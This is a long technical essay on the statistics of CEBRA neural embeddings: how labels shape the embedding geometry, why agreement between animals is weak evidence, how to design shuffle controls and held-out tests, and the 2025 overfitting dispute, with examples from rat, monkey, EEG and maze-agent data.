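| Positions compared | Label is a number | Label is an angle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm and 80 cm | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 5 cm and 155 cm | 0.94 | 0.20 |

With number labels, 5 cm is closer to the middle of the track than to the far end, but with angle labels it is much closer to the far end. A decoder could read position from either embedding, and both should beat their shuffled versions. The loss is little help in choosing between them, because drawing positives from a 10 cm window limits both labels to about 4 bits.

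CEBRA's test on synthetic data does not address this problem. In it, 100 simulated neurons responded to a hidden two-dimensional variable scattered around the curve $(c,\, 2\sin c)$, with $c$ between 0 and $2\pi$. This wavy curve is open, with ends more than six units apart. The label was $c$, treated as an ordinary number, and CEBRA recovered the hidden variable better than pi-VAE and two label-free methods did. But the researchers had generated the curve from the label, so they knew that both had two separate ends. If they had treated $c$ as an angle, training would have pulled the ends of the curve together. With a real recording, nobody knows in advance which version of the label matches the activity.

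### Discrete labels and the corners of a simplex

A similar theorem for discrete labels comes from research on image classifiers. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a loss similar to the one in CEBRA's discrete mode. If all $K$ classes are equally common, the embedding has at least $K-1$ dimensions and the encoder can produce any arrangement of points, then the loss reaches its minimum only if every class collapses to a single point and the $K$ points form the corners of a regular simplex.

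A regular simplex is a set of points all equally far from one another. Two classes lie at opposite poles of the sphere, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. With $K$ classes, the cosine similarity between any two corners is $-1/(K-1)$.

With the labels "left" and "right", the maze network's activity would therefore form two dots at opposite poles. Each dot would contain steps from the shared corridor and from the far side of a loop. A continuous variable can produce the same plot, even though the plot would look like strong evidence for two categories. If a researcher labels positions on the 160 cm track "west" below 80 cm and "east" above it, the ideal embedding puts 79 cm and 81 cm at opposite poles and 1 cm in the same place as 79 cm.

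A simplex also removes any relations among the classes. In the reaching experiment, the monkey reached for eight targets arranged in a circle. If the eight directions form a simplex, each pair has a cosine similarity of −1/7, so neighbouring directions are as far apart as opposite ones. If the same directions were coded as an angle, they would form a ring.

Trained networks come close to this ideal. Graf and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The loss reached 824.731, against a theoretical minimum of 824.487, and five times as much training lowered it to 824.523. The classes were closer together than the theorem predicts. Graf and colleagues attribute this to the network's last step, which turned negative outputs into zeros, so no two classes could be more than a right angle apart. CEBRA's encoders have no such step after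 their last layer.

Adding a label-free loss can prevent the collapse. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, analysed the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sup}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Self}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sup}}$ uses the class labels, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Self}}$ compares each image only with altered copies of itself, and the researcher chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For $m$ classes of $n$ images each, and with enough dimensions, they proved that every optimal embedding belongs to a family with one parameter, $\delta$. Two images of the same class have the similarity

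$$1 - \delta^2\,\frac{mn}{mn-1}$$

At $\delta = 0$ the classes have collapsed, and at $\delta = 1$ every image is equally far from every other, so the classes are no longer visible. Settings such as $\alpha$ determine where the optimum falls in between. In this idealised model, even the spread of points within a cluster depends on the researcher's settings rather than on the images. CEBRA's hybrid mode also adds a label-free loss, but that loss pairs moments that are close in time, so the result applies only by analogy.

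### What a real encoder can and cannot do

These theorems describe encoders that reach the minimum of the loss, and real encoders may stop well short of it. Graf and colleagues assigned random labels to a growing share of the training images and counted the training steps needed to fit every image. For ordinary classifiers, the number of steps rose roughly in line with the share of random labels. With the supervised contrastive loss, it rose much faster, and beyond 80% random labels on CIFAR-10 the network never fitted all the training images. Labels with no basis in the images are therefore harder to fit with supervised contrastive training, but a network that fits up to 80% random labels is still memorising a great deal.

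The monkey recordings also count against the strongest version of the sceptical case. With target direction as the label, an ideal encoder would have discarded the difference between active and passive movement, but that difference dominated the embedding. One reason may be that the team used four dimensions, while a simplex of eight classes needs seven. Some structure from the neural activity itself therefore survived training, but nobody can tell how much from a label-guided embedding alone. The plots average paths over trials with the same target direction, so the labels also affected the picture after training.

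The encoder is also limited to continuous functions, so it must map activity patterns that are close enough together to nearby points in the embedding. It can still map distant patterns to nearby points. For example, it can bend an open curve of activity until the ends meet, and the resulting ring doesn't show that the ends were apart in the original activity.

It is harder for an encoder to cut a loop open into a line. Suppose a rat runs around a circular track 160 cm long, its neural activity forms a true loop, and the researcher labels position from 0 to 160, with a seam where the numbers restart. Activity is nearly the same just before and just after the seam, but the labels for those moments are at opposite ends of the line. A continuous encoder's output therefore has to run back along the whole line within a short stretch of track. If that stretch is 2 cm long, about 1% of the moments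 land on the return path, at places that don't match their labels. In a plot they would look like stray points, and a position decoder would make its largest errors near the seam.

A ring obtained with angle labels is therefore poor evidence that the activity forms a ring. A clean line obtained with number labels, with no cluster of errors at the seam, is better evidence that the activity has two separate ends. Likewise, when the track is divided into "west" and "east", some moments should fall between the two clusters if the activity changes smoothly at 80 cm.

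### Which parts of the rat's ring come from the labels

The rat dataset labels each moment with three numbers, the rat's position and two binary values that mark running right or left. Plotted alone, these labels form two parallel line segments, one for each direction. With position in metres, each segment is 1.6 long, and the two are $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4) apart along their whole length. Their Betti numbers are (2,0,0), meaning two pieces and no loop. The ring in the embedding had (1,1,0), meaning one piece and one loop.

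The labels can account for much of this ring because they specify two separate strands and the order of positions along each. If position were the only label, running direction would be part of $z$, and an ideal encoder would put the rightward and leftward runs on top of each other.

But the labels do not make the strands join into a ring at the ends of the track, where the rat reverses direction, because nothing in the labels makes the strands closer there than in the middle. In the supplement's sampling scheme for this dataset, a positive always has the same running direction as its reference, so no positive pair links the strands. In one set of comparisons, Schneider and colleagues treated direction as a continuous variable. Some positive pairs can then link opposite directions, but these pairs can occur anywhere along the track.

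The joins must come from the recording and the encoder. The rat turns around at the ends of the track, so its neural activity passes between the rightward and leftward patterns there, and a continuous encoder's output has to change with it. The encoder's time window helps to smooth this change, because each embedded point depends on ten time bins and shares nine of them with the next point. Even an abrupt switch in neural activity would therefore be spread over several points.

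The topological test also tolerates small gaps. For the embedding to count as one piece, only one of the joins has to be narrower than the threshold taken from the shuffled embeddings. The other join only has to be narrow compared with the whole ring.

The joins therefore show that the neurons' activity at the end of a rightward run leads into their activity at the start of a leftward run, which the labels did not specify. This is a modest finding, since any network that tracked position and direction without sudden jumps would give the same result. CEBRA-Time, which used no position or direction labels, also produced a ring, and this is stronger evidence about the activity.

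### Why agreement between animals is weak evidence

Schneider and colleagues also point out that embeddings from different rats look alike. The electrodes recorded different neurons in each rat, so this similarity might seem to reveal a structure common to all the brains. To measure the similarity, they divided the track into 100 bins for each running direction and averaged the embedded points in each bin. They then used linear regression to predict one rat's averages from another's. Consistency is the R² of this regression.

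| Method | When the method used labels | Consistency across rats (R², %) |
|---|---|---|
| CEBRA-Behaviour | in training only | 94.3 |
| CEBRA-Time | never | 77.1 |
| Extended pi-VAE | in training and when computing the embedding | 74.7 |
| t-SNE | never | 67.9 |
| autoLFADS | never | 64.2 |
| Extended pi-VAE | in training only | 53.1 |
| UMAP | never | 41.1 |

AutoLFADS models how the activity evolves over time, while t-SNE and UMAP are general plotting methods that try to keep neighbouring points together.

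All four rats ran on the same kind of track and had the same kind of labels. If position and direction are recoverable in every rat, Proposition 7 implies that each ideal embedding is an affine copy of the same set of labels. Linear regression can map one affine copy perfectly onto another, so the expected consistency is 100%, however differently the four brains arrange their activity. According to the supplement, its consistency theorems also hold whatever process turns the hidden variables into activity, provided that those variables have the same distribution in each dataset. A score of 94.3% shows that position and direction are recoverable in all four rats, which the decoding results had already suggested.

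Consistency across rats also cannot distinguish the line from the ring. The embeddings would agree whether the researcher used number labels for every rat, which produce lines, or angle labels, which produce rings.

CEBRA's consistency was 17.2 points lower without labels, even though its plots with and without them look alike. The extended pi-VAE used labels in training for both of its scores, so the 21.6-point difference between them reflects only the effect of also giving it labels when computing the embedding.

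The 77.1% for CEBRA-Time is more informative, since no behavioural labels guided the training. The score still depends partly on labels, because the averaging matches the rats by position and direction. It did not differ significantly from the scores of t-SNE, autoLFADS or the extended pi-VAE with labels at both stages in the supplement's statistical tests. The team also chose the methods' settings to maximise consistency across repeated runs, a related quantity, which may have raised all the scores somewhat.

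Linear regression can also give a high R² when two embeddings differ substantially. Suppose one rat's embedding spaces positions evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and another's places each position at the square of that value. The first half of the track then takes up only a quarter of the second rat's line. The R² between the two is still 93.75%, even though the embeddings suggest that the two brains divide their activity quite differently across the track.

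Agreement across repeated runs on the same recording is even weaker evidence. Schneider and colleagues compared ten runs with one another, making 90 comparisons. The runs shared the same labels, activity and settings, so their agreement shows that the algorithm is stable. A stable algorithm would also reproduce a shape imposed by the labels in every run. Training one embedding jointly on several animals raised consistency further, but joint training draws positive samples from other animals with matching labels, which directly pulls the animals' embeddings together.

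Differences between embeddings that remain despite shared labels are more informative. In the film experiment, every visual area of the mouse brain had the same labels, taken from the same film. After joint training, embeddings from two separate sets of neurons in the primary visual cortex agreed more with each other than with embeddings from other areas. The shared labels cannot have produced this difference. The areas may process the film differently, or some may only carry its features less reliably, since a noisier recording would also lower the agreement.

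## What shuffled labels can and cannot rule out

If the real labels score no better than shuffled ones, the embedding gives no reason to think the network encodes the concept. If they score better, the conclusion depends on which links the shuffle broke.

### What each shuffle tests

Every shuffle tests a null hypothesis, the statement that the researcher hopes to reject. The four common ways to rearrange labels each test a different null hypothesis.

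| What the researcher rearranges | What stays intact | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of single moments | How often each label occurs | Every order of the labels was equally likely, whatever the activity |
| The whole series of labels, shifted in time | The label's rhythm and smoothness | Labels and activity are unrelated, and the statistics of the shifted series do not change over the recording |
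| Labels of whole laps or trials | The label's course within a lap | Any lap's labels could equally well have gone with any other lap's activity |
| Labels of whole sessions | Everything within a session | A session's activity predicts its own labels no better than it predicts another session's |

The right way to shuffle depends on the label. Swapping labels between whole laps suits a label that differs from lap to lap, such as the direction of the next turn. It is nearly useless for a rat's position on a track, because the rat runs much the same course every lap. One lap's positions fit another lap's activity almost as well as their own, so the shuffled data still contain most of the link between position and activity.

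To turn the comparison into a test, the researcher makes $B$ shuffles and counts how many score at least as well as the real labels:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : S_b \ge S_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}$$

Here $S_b$ is the score of shuffle $b$, and $p$ is the probability of a result at least this good if the null hypothesis is true. If 3 of 199 shuffles match or beat the real labels, $p$ is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.02. The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so $p$ can never be zero. Many papers plot a single shuffled embedding, which can't give a $p$ below 1/2, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles.

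### Why the encoder must be retrained

The researcher has to train a new encoder on every shuffle. Suppose they instead train one encoder on the real labels and compare its scores on the real and permuted labels. If the encoder has memorised the training labels, it will score well on them and badly on every permuted set, even when the activity is pure noise. Scoring on held-out data removes this error, but still doesn't show how well the same training procedure does on shuffled labels.

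Searching over settings can also make an unrelated label look better than shuffled ones. If a researcher tries 20 combinations of settings on a label that has nothing to do with the activity, the best of the 20 random validation scores will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If each shuffle gets only one combination, the unrelated label will typically score higher than about 97% of the shuffles. To avoid this, the researcher can either repeat the search for every shuffle or compare scores on test data not used in the search.

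It also matters whether the researcher shuffles the labels or the activity. The two are equivalent if the label is discrete and the encoder reads one moment at a time, but CEBRA users often work with continuous labels and windows of ten time bins. By default, CEBRA picks positives for continuous labels using the label's changes over a fixed interval. On the 160 cm track, the rat's position changes by a few centimetres in a fraction of a second. After a point-by-point shuffle of the labels, these changes become differences between unrelated places, averaging about 53 cm if the rat covers the track evenly, so positives come from almost anywhere. The shuffled encoder therefore trains on positives that match the reference much less closely than the real encoder's do, and part of the gap between their scores may reflect that. Drawing positives from a bell curve of fixed width avoids the problem.

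Shuffling the activity does not alter the labels or how they change over time, but it fills each window with ten unrelated moments. Neighbouring windows still share nine of their ten moments. If the researcher holds out single moments at random, the windows for those moments overlap with training windows, so an encoder that has only memorised its training data can score well on the held-out moments.

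### The overfitting dispute

In early 2025, CEBRA user Jake Graving (jgraving) reported in issue 226 on CEBRA's code repository, *How to test for: overfitting in CEBRA Supervised Embeddings*, that CEBRA could fail this control. Graving randomly permuted the neural data in the example rat and monkey recordings and left the labels intact. The embeddings remained highly consistent with those from the original data, decoding accuracy stayed high, and the InfoNCE loss stayed low.

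Graving concluded that the encoder was overfitting by memorising accidental matches between activity and labels. He argued that any sufficiently flexible encoder should be expected to produce high consistency and good decoding even when there is no real link between the two. He also objected that the documentation encouraged users to enlarge the network, and he called for a correction to the paper and the software, or a retraction if the problems could not be resolved. His report probably dates from around late February or early March 2025, because he created the separate repository for his code, *cebra_shuffle_overfit*, on 24 February and was still updating it on 3 March.

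After further analysis and discussion, Graving edited the report and withdrew most of the general claim, writing that the failure "only occurs in specific circumstances with small datasets, large models and extended training time". Using a train/validation split and checking the loss curves is enough to detect it. He also acknowledged that the published results came from held-out test sets and that the package already had validation functions. The maintainers made validation more prominent in the demos and added best-practice guidance. CEBRA's *Demo Notebooks* page now lists a best-practices notebook first.

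The three conditions in the correction make sense given how CEBRA trains. According to CEBRA's documentation, the number of training examples is the number of steps times the batch size, regardless of the recording's length. With 10,000 steps and a batch size of 512, training uses 5.12 million reference moments. Each moment in a recording of 5,000 therefore serves as a reference about 1,000 times, which gives a large network plenty of opportunity to memorise the recording. In a recording of 500,000 moments, the figure is about ten.

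Both positions in the dispute are partly right. This objection does not apply to published decoding scores from held-out trips. But a plot, a loss or a consistency score computed on the training data may look just as good when the activity is unrelated to the labels. An encoder that memorises labels arranges its points by those labels whether the activity is real or shuffled, so the two embeddings will resemble each other.

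Some current advice could lead users to mistake memorisation for a good result. The CEBRA documentation now tells users to run shuffle controls, to stop training early on small datasets, and not to decode labels from an embedding trained on those same labels unless they split the data at the start. But it still suggests adding hidden units when embeddings are inconsistent between runs, and a bigger network may become consistent by memorising. It also says that a well-trained model should have a loss below about 6.1. With a batch of 512, that is only 0.2 bits below the loss of an encoder that has learned nothing, and memorising can lower the training loss by more than that. A demo for iTuna, a package for comparing repeated training runs, is based on CEBRA's best-practices notebook and treats a consistency above 0.9 as generally reliable. The demo uses no labels and checks validation data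 too, but applying the same threshold to a label-guided embedding of training data would risk accepting a result like Graving's.

### Two shuffle controls from other recordings

Rashidi, Bain and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data*, trained a network without CEBRA on structural brain scans from 108 people. The network compares two scans and predicts which person did better on a spatial task, such as recognising a rotated object. With the true mental rotation scores, the loss fell on both the training and the test set. With shuffled scores, the training loss kept falling while the test loss diverged, which is the pattern that reveals memorisation.

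A researcher who looked only at the training loss would have thought the permuted scores worked. The contrast between real and permuted scores is good evidence that the scans predict the scores. Rashidi and colleagues take it as confirmation of a genuine anatomical signal, but permuting the scores between people also breaks any link that runs through a third factor, such as age, so this control can't show what the network detected.

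In *Dyadic Neural Dynamics*, Glushanina, McCleod and colleagues (2025) applied CEBRA to EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, from eight pairs of people in conversation. In each pair, one person told two personal stories while the other listened and offered support, and then they swapped roles. The team tried several labels, including one for each interaction and one for whether the pair had swapped roles yet.

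Shuffling the labels or the EEG reduced the goodness of fit to 0 for every label for which the team reported this control, which means the loss stayed close to 6.24, the natural logarithm of the batch size of 512. The team trained for only 5,000 steps on what appear to be more than 600,000 moments, so each moment served as a reference about four times. This is very different from the conditions in which Graving saw memorisation.

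The team also worried that CEBRA might have learned from jumps in the EEG where they had cut out bad stretches and joined the remaining pieces. They had removed the same stretches from both people's recordings, so the joins fell at the same moments in both. Shuffling the labels can't detect this, because it breaks their relation to the joins as well as to the rest of the recording. To test for it, the team made further random cuts of 50 milliseconds, with five in one recording and, in the other, five plus enough to shift all the existing joins. With a label for each interaction, goodness of fit was 3.134 before these cuts and 3.131 after.

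This control is a sensible addition to a shuffle because it changes one suspected cause and leaves the real signal in place. It makes the aligned joins an unlikely explanation for the result, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

### Why slow signals defeat point-by-point shuffles

Firing rates drift over a recording as electrodes move and animals tire. Many labels also change slowly. Two slow signals can easily rise or fall together by accident, which statisticians call a nonsense correlation. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study in which the activity of mouse neurons appeared to correlate with cryptocurrency prices.

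Shuffling the labels across individual time points removes their slow variation as well as any link to the network's activity. The real labels are smooth and the shuffled ones are jagged, so the two can give different results even when neither is related to the activity.

The size of the error follows from a standard approximation. Suppose the correlation of each signal with its own past shrinks by a constant factor per step, $\rho_x$ for one and $\rho_y$ for the other. If the signals are unrelated, the correlation between them over $T$ steps has a standard deviation of about

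$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+\rho_x\rho_y}{1-\rho_x\rho_y}}$$

For a shuffled label, $\rho_y$ is zero and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 50,000 steps, as in the maze agent's training data, and a factor of 0.98 for both signals, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of 0.0045. Without shuffling, chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.031, seven times as large, because the 50,000 steps are equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. A correlation of 0.06 is 13 standard deviations from zero when judged against the shuffles, but less than two by the correct measure, so it is weak evidence of a real relationship.

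Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that a standard analysis can wrongly classify many neurons as representing action values. An action value is how much reward an animal expects from an available action, and many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent these values. Animals learn action values over tens of trials, so the values change slowly. They simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, and ran the standard regression on action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The regression classified 42% of these neurons as representing an action value, compared with about 10% expected by chance. It classified the same percentage of simulated neurons that really did represent action values.

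Real recordings gave similar results. The same analysis found "action values" in 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, though neither recording was related to the task. More trials did not help, and they make the problem worse for neurons whose firing rates wander randomly, because the test's estimated uncertainty shrinks while the drift continues. An earlier study permuted spike counts within each block of trials, but this still classified unrelated neurons as encoding action values because it doesn't account for all the slow variation in firing.

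Swapping sessions, so that each neuron had to match the action values of its own session more closely than those of other sessions, worked better. With this test, the share of action-value neurons in earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, fell from 32% to 3.6%. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein concluded that the claim about the striatum had still not been properly tested. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* reanalysed neuronal recordings in reply. Its reviewers found its answer on slow signals convincing, but were less convinced by its answer to a second criticism, that neurons encoding a related variable can be mistaken for action-value neurons.

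The EEG study may contain an example of the same problem. Glushanina and colleagues noticed that finer labels fitted better, so they tried 30 equally spaced random labels to test whether any fine division would fit better. These scored 2.71, compared with 2.61 for labels that identified the pair of people. If the 30 labels had varied at random from moment to moment, they should have scored about zero, as the shuffled labels did. Most likely each label covered a stretch of consecutive time, and the encoder identified the stretch from whatever stayed steady within it.

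That casts doubt on what the scores for the other labels measured. The label for role order scored 0.988 out of 1 bit, but it also separates the earlier part of a session from the later part, and electrodes can dry out in between. When the team removed the channels associated with listening and speech, the score fell only to 0.979. They suggest that the relevant activity is spread widely over the brain, but slow drift in all the channels would also leave the score nearly unchanged. When they tested on a pair left out of training, the mean score was 0.31 for pairs of women and 0.13 for mixed pairs, although a nearest-neighbour decoder still identified the role order 96% and 85% of the time, respectively.

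Slow drift is much less of a problem for labels that recur quickly. The rat passes every position on every round trip, so a decoder can't use slow drift over the session to locate the rat on a new trip. The gap between real and shuffled position labels in the rat data is too large, and position changes too quickly, for drift to be a likely explanation.

### Shuffles that keep the timing

*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) compares ten ways of testing for a link between slow signals. Harris simulated ten neurons over 200 trials, along with an unrelated label that switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials. An ordinary regression test gave a significant result in all 1,000 simulations. Cross-validation on randomly chosen trials also showed a link every time. When blocks of consecutive trials were held out instead, cross-validation showed a link in 54% of simulations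 for the switching label and 92% for a continuous one. Tests on held-out data therefore need to account for correlation between nearby trials, just as shuffles do.

Two of the methods gave accurate results throughout. The first works when the experimenter generated the label at random. They can generate new label sequences by the same procedure, which Harris calls pseudosessions, and compare the real score with the scores for those. Pseudosessions have the right smoothness because they come from the same source as the real labels. The second method swaps labels between whole sessions, and it works for behaviour that the experimenter doesn't control. It needs at least five sessions, which have 120 possible orders and so allow a smallest $p$ of 1/120. It can still find a spurious link if the recordings and the behaviour both get worse from one session to the next.

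With only one session, the researcher can shift one series in time, provided that series is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over the session. In the version Harris recommends, a central segment of the labels stays fixed while the activity shifts by up to $N$ steps in either direction. If $m$ of the $2N+1$ positions fit at least as well as the unshifted one, counting the unshifted one itself, then $p = m/(N+1)$. With 19 steps each way and no shifted position fitting as well, $p$ is 1/20, or 0.05. The denominator is $N+1$ rather than $2N+1$ as a precaution, because neighbouring shifts resemble each other. In simulations, this test gave false alarms less than 3% of the time and detected a real link 100% or 89% of the time, depending on the label.

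Circular shifts, which move the end of the series to the beginning, are more popular because they use all the data, but they gave many more false positives. Joining the old end to the old beginning usually creates a sudden jump, which makes the shifted data harder to fit than the real data.

### A shuffle that changes nothing

The maze agent shows the opposite failure, in which a control rejects a link that exists. The agent strictly alternates, so the observer labels successive laps left, right, left, right. Because the activity changes slowly, a careful researcher might shift the labels by whole laps instead of shuffling them point by point.

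| Lap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | L | R | L | R | L | R |
| Shifted by one lap | R | L | R | L | R | L |
| Shifted by two laps | L | R | L | R | L | R |

In every row, laps 1, 3 and 5 share one label and laps 2, 4 and 6 share the other. CEBRA uses a discrete label only to match moments, so the positive pairs are the same in all three rows. The "control" therefore repeats the real analysis, except that the second row swaps the names of the clusters. If training gave identical results each time, every shift would tie with the real labels and $p$ would be 1. In practice, random variation in training would decide the order, and $p$ could take any value. This would happen even if the difference between left and right completely dominated the network's activity.

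Shifting by part of a lap doesn't solve the problem. The agent's path repeats every two laps, or about 700 steps. The real labels cut this cycle in half at the junction, and a shift of half a lap moves the cuts to the far side of the loops. If the activity identifies where the agent is in the cycle, an encoder can learn either division. The shifted labels will score well because they are still linked to the activity.

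Generating new labels by the original procedure also fails, because strict alternation allows only two sequences, one starting with left and one with right, and both produce the same pairs.

Permuting the labels of whole laps at random does change the pairs. The training data contain 142 laps, and a random order agrees with the real labels on about 71 of them, give or take 6. If the activity differs between the two kinds of lap, the real labels should easily outperform the shuffled ones. But anything that alternates from lap to lap will pass this test. The last turn is always the opposite of the next one, so "has just turned right" and "is about to turn left" mark the same steps in the corridor, and no shuffle of these labels can show whether the activity reflects a plan for the next turn or a memory of the last one.

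The researcher has to fix this when recording the data. The extra walls that forced each turn in the training data could also be used to force turns in a random order. The last turn would then be a random label, and the researcher could test it against newly drawn sequences. To separate memory of the last turn from the plan for the next one, the researcher would also need laps on which the agent fails to alternate.

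### Control tasks and the capacity of the encoder

A shuffle on held-out data shows that the encoder did not just memorise the training labels, but not how much it had to transform the data to produce the arrangement. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this for probes, small classifiers that predict a linguistic property, such as part of speech, from a language model's activity.

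Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be class 7 and "run" class 3. A probe that can recognise words and has enough capacity to memorise their labels will get them right in new sentences too. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real property minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy on the real property but low selectivity might have learned that property from its training examples, using the network's activity only to identify the word.

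A control task differs from a shuffle because its labels follow an arbitrary rule that carries over to new data, and a larger encoder can learn more of that rule. Shuffled labels follow no such rule, so an encoder of any size should score at chance on held-out data.

For the maze, a researcher could divide the two-lap cycle into 40 sections, toss a coin once for each section, and label it "heads" or "tails" on every repetition. In an invented example, a large encoder might separate left from right with 96% accuracy on new laps and heads from tails with 94%, giving a selectivity of 2 points. The left-right embedding would be weak evidence that the activity encodes left and right in particular, because the same encoder could have produced a similar embedding for almost any of the $2^{40}$ ways to label the sections. If a linear encoder reached 93% and 60%, its selectivity would be 33 points,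 and the activity would distinguish left from right better than it distinguishes an arbitrary grouping.

The comparison is stricter when the control label resembles the real one. Coin tosses change far more often along the path than "left" and "right" do, and that alone makes them harder to learn. The half-lap shift was useless as a shuffle, but it is a better control than coin tosses. Its two values are equally common, and it switches as often as the real label but at places unrelated to a choice. If the encoder arranges the shifted labels as neatly as the real ones, the activity represents the next turn no better than it represents an arbitrary division of the path.

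### A weak link can pass

Passing a shuffle test shows only that the labels and the activity are related, even when the embedding is retrained on the shuffled labels, evaluated on held-out data and tested against the right null hypothesis. The concept can therefore be recovered from the activity to some degree. Whether the concept organises the activity depends on how much of the activity's geometry it accounts for, which the $p$-value doesn't measure.

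Suppose a label has a correlation of 0.05 with one direction of the activity and none with any other. It accounts for 0.25% of the variance along that direction and even less of the total variance. With 1,000 independent moments, shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of 0.032, so the test will often fail to distinguish the real correlation from the shuffled ones. With 10,000 moments, the standard deviation falls to 0.01, and the real correlation, now five standard deviations from zero, will almost certainly exceed those from all 999 shuffles. The longer recording gives much stronger evidence that the association exists, but the label still accounts for only 0.25% of the variance along that direction.

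## What held-out data and held-out variables add

A shuffle control can show that the labels and the activity are related. A held-out test shows whether that relation extends to the data or variables the researcher held out.

- If they hold out part of the recording, success shows that the encoder did more than memorise its training moments.
- If they hold out whole animals or networks, success shows that the relation is not peculiar to one individual.
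- If they hold out a stretch of the label's range, or one condition of the task, success shows that the activity represents the label in much the same way in circumstances absent from training.
- If they hold out a variable by never giving it to the encoder, success shows that a decoder can read it from an arrangement it did not help to make. It may still be correlated with the labels that did.

### How neighbouring moments leak

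A test on held-out moments is fair only if those moments are separate from the training data. CEBRA's ten-bin windows overlap, so moments held out at random share data with the training set.

If a researcher holds out a random 20% of the points, the chance that both immediate neighbours of a held-out point are also held out is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of held-out points have an immediate neighbour in the training set that shares nine of their ten bins.

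This overlap can produce excellent decoding from neurons that fire at random. If an encoder averages the activity of each of 100 such neurons over the window, the averages for successive points have a correlation of 0.9, so the squared distance between them is typically a tenth of that between unrelated points. A nearest-neighbour decoder will therefore almost always pick a training point next to the held-out one and copy its position. A rat running at 40 cm per second moves 1 cm in each 25-millisecond bin, so the typical error will be about 1 cm, compared with CEBRA's 5.8 cm on held-out trips with real activity.

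Schneider and colleagues avoided most of this problem by holding out whole round trips. A single cut through the recording also works fairly well. The iTuna demo trains on the first 80% of a rat recording and validates on the last 20%. It leaves no gap between the two parts, but with one cut only a few points are close enough to the boundary to be affected. Discarding nine points at each boundary stops ten-bin windows from overlapping.

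Smoothing can require a much longer gap between training and held-out data. The monkey recordings had 1-millisecond bins, so a ten-bin window covered only 10 milliseconds, but the team had already smoothed the activity with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was 40 milliseconds. In pure noise, this smoothing produces a correlation of 0.37 between moments 80 milliseconds apart and 0.02 between moments 160 milliseconds apart, so a safe gap would be about 160 milliseconds. Slow drift can last for minutes, and no practical gap removes the correlation it causes.

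It also matters whether the test data are withheld from the encoder or only from the decoder. Schneider and colleagues trained CEBRA-Time on the full rat recording and split the data only for the decoder. The encoder never received positions, so it could not leak them, but it had already been trained on the activity from the test trips. The decoding score therefore doesn't show how well the encoder would handle a new recording.

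### Other animals and other networks

An encoder trained on one rat cannot be applied directly to another, because the electrodes record different neurons. The same problem arises with two artificial networks trained from different random starting weights, since unit 5 in one need not correspond to unit 5 in the other. EEG is easier because the electrodes sit in roughly the same places on every head, so Glushanina and colleagues could test on a pair of people left out of training.

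Schneider and colleagues trained CEBRA on some of the rats and then adapted it to an unseen rat. One step of adaptation reduced the position error by 10 cm, and the adapted encoder reached a low error sooner than one trained only on the new rat. Such transfer is useful for decoding, but the adaptation used the new rat's position labels. All the rats also ran on the same kind of track, so part of what transferred may have been the layout of the labels.

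For an artificial network, the simplest approach is to train several copies, fit an embedding to each and count how many pass the test on their own held-out data. If nine out of ten maze agents pass, that is better evidence about agents of this type than another 50,000 steps of data from one agent.

### The monkey's reaching hand

The monkey experiment includes held-out trials and, less clearly, a held-out variable. The recordings came from area 2 of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and limb position. On passive trials, a 2-newton force bumped the monkey's hand towards one of eight targets. Each trial supplied 600 milliseconds of activity. The paper gives 364 trials in a caption about active trials, but it also reports 18 to 30 trials per direction, so 364 is more likely the total for active and passive trials together.

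The team trained a 16-dimensional embedding with the hand's horizontal and vertical position as labels. On 26 held-out trials, they decoded the hand's path with an R² of 88%. A linear regression on all the neurons reached 74%, and the extended pi-VAE reached 82%.

Hand position can therefore be recovered from these neurons, and the encoder extracts it better than a linear readout does. But a high R² does not show that the activity follows the hand in detail, because reaches towards the same target are similar. Kudryashova, Hurwitz and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *BAND*, using recordings from monkey motor cortex in a similar task. They predicted the hand's velocity on each trial from the average of all reaches to the same target, without using any neural activity, and obtained an R² of 86.8% on ordinary reaches and 83.5% when a force pushed the hand off course.

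A decoder could therefore score about 84% just by identifying which target the monkey was reaching for. If that were also true of hand position in Schneider and colleagues' recording, an R² of 88% would mean that the embedding captured only a quarter of the remaining variation, since (88 − 84)/(100 − 84) is 0.25. Subtracting the average path for each direction before computing R² would show how much of that variation the embedding captured.

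Kudryashova and colleagues also tested CEBRA on variation within a direction. As the monkeys corrected for the force, their hand velocity oscillated four or five times a second, with timing that varied across trials. CEBRA's predictions matched this timing with a score of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. A recurrent network trained only to predict velocity scored 0.80, so CEBRA had recovered some of the available detail but not all of it.

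Trial type (active or passive) may have been a held-out variable. According to the main text of the CEBRA paper, the team could readily decode it from embeddings with eight or more dimensions, using position only, while direction was harder to decode. The figure caption instead describes a separate encoder for each variable, with target direction as the label for the direction score. If the caption is right, direction was not held out. The plots give clearer evidence for trial type, because active and passive trials followed visibly different paths in an embedding trained with hand position as its only label.

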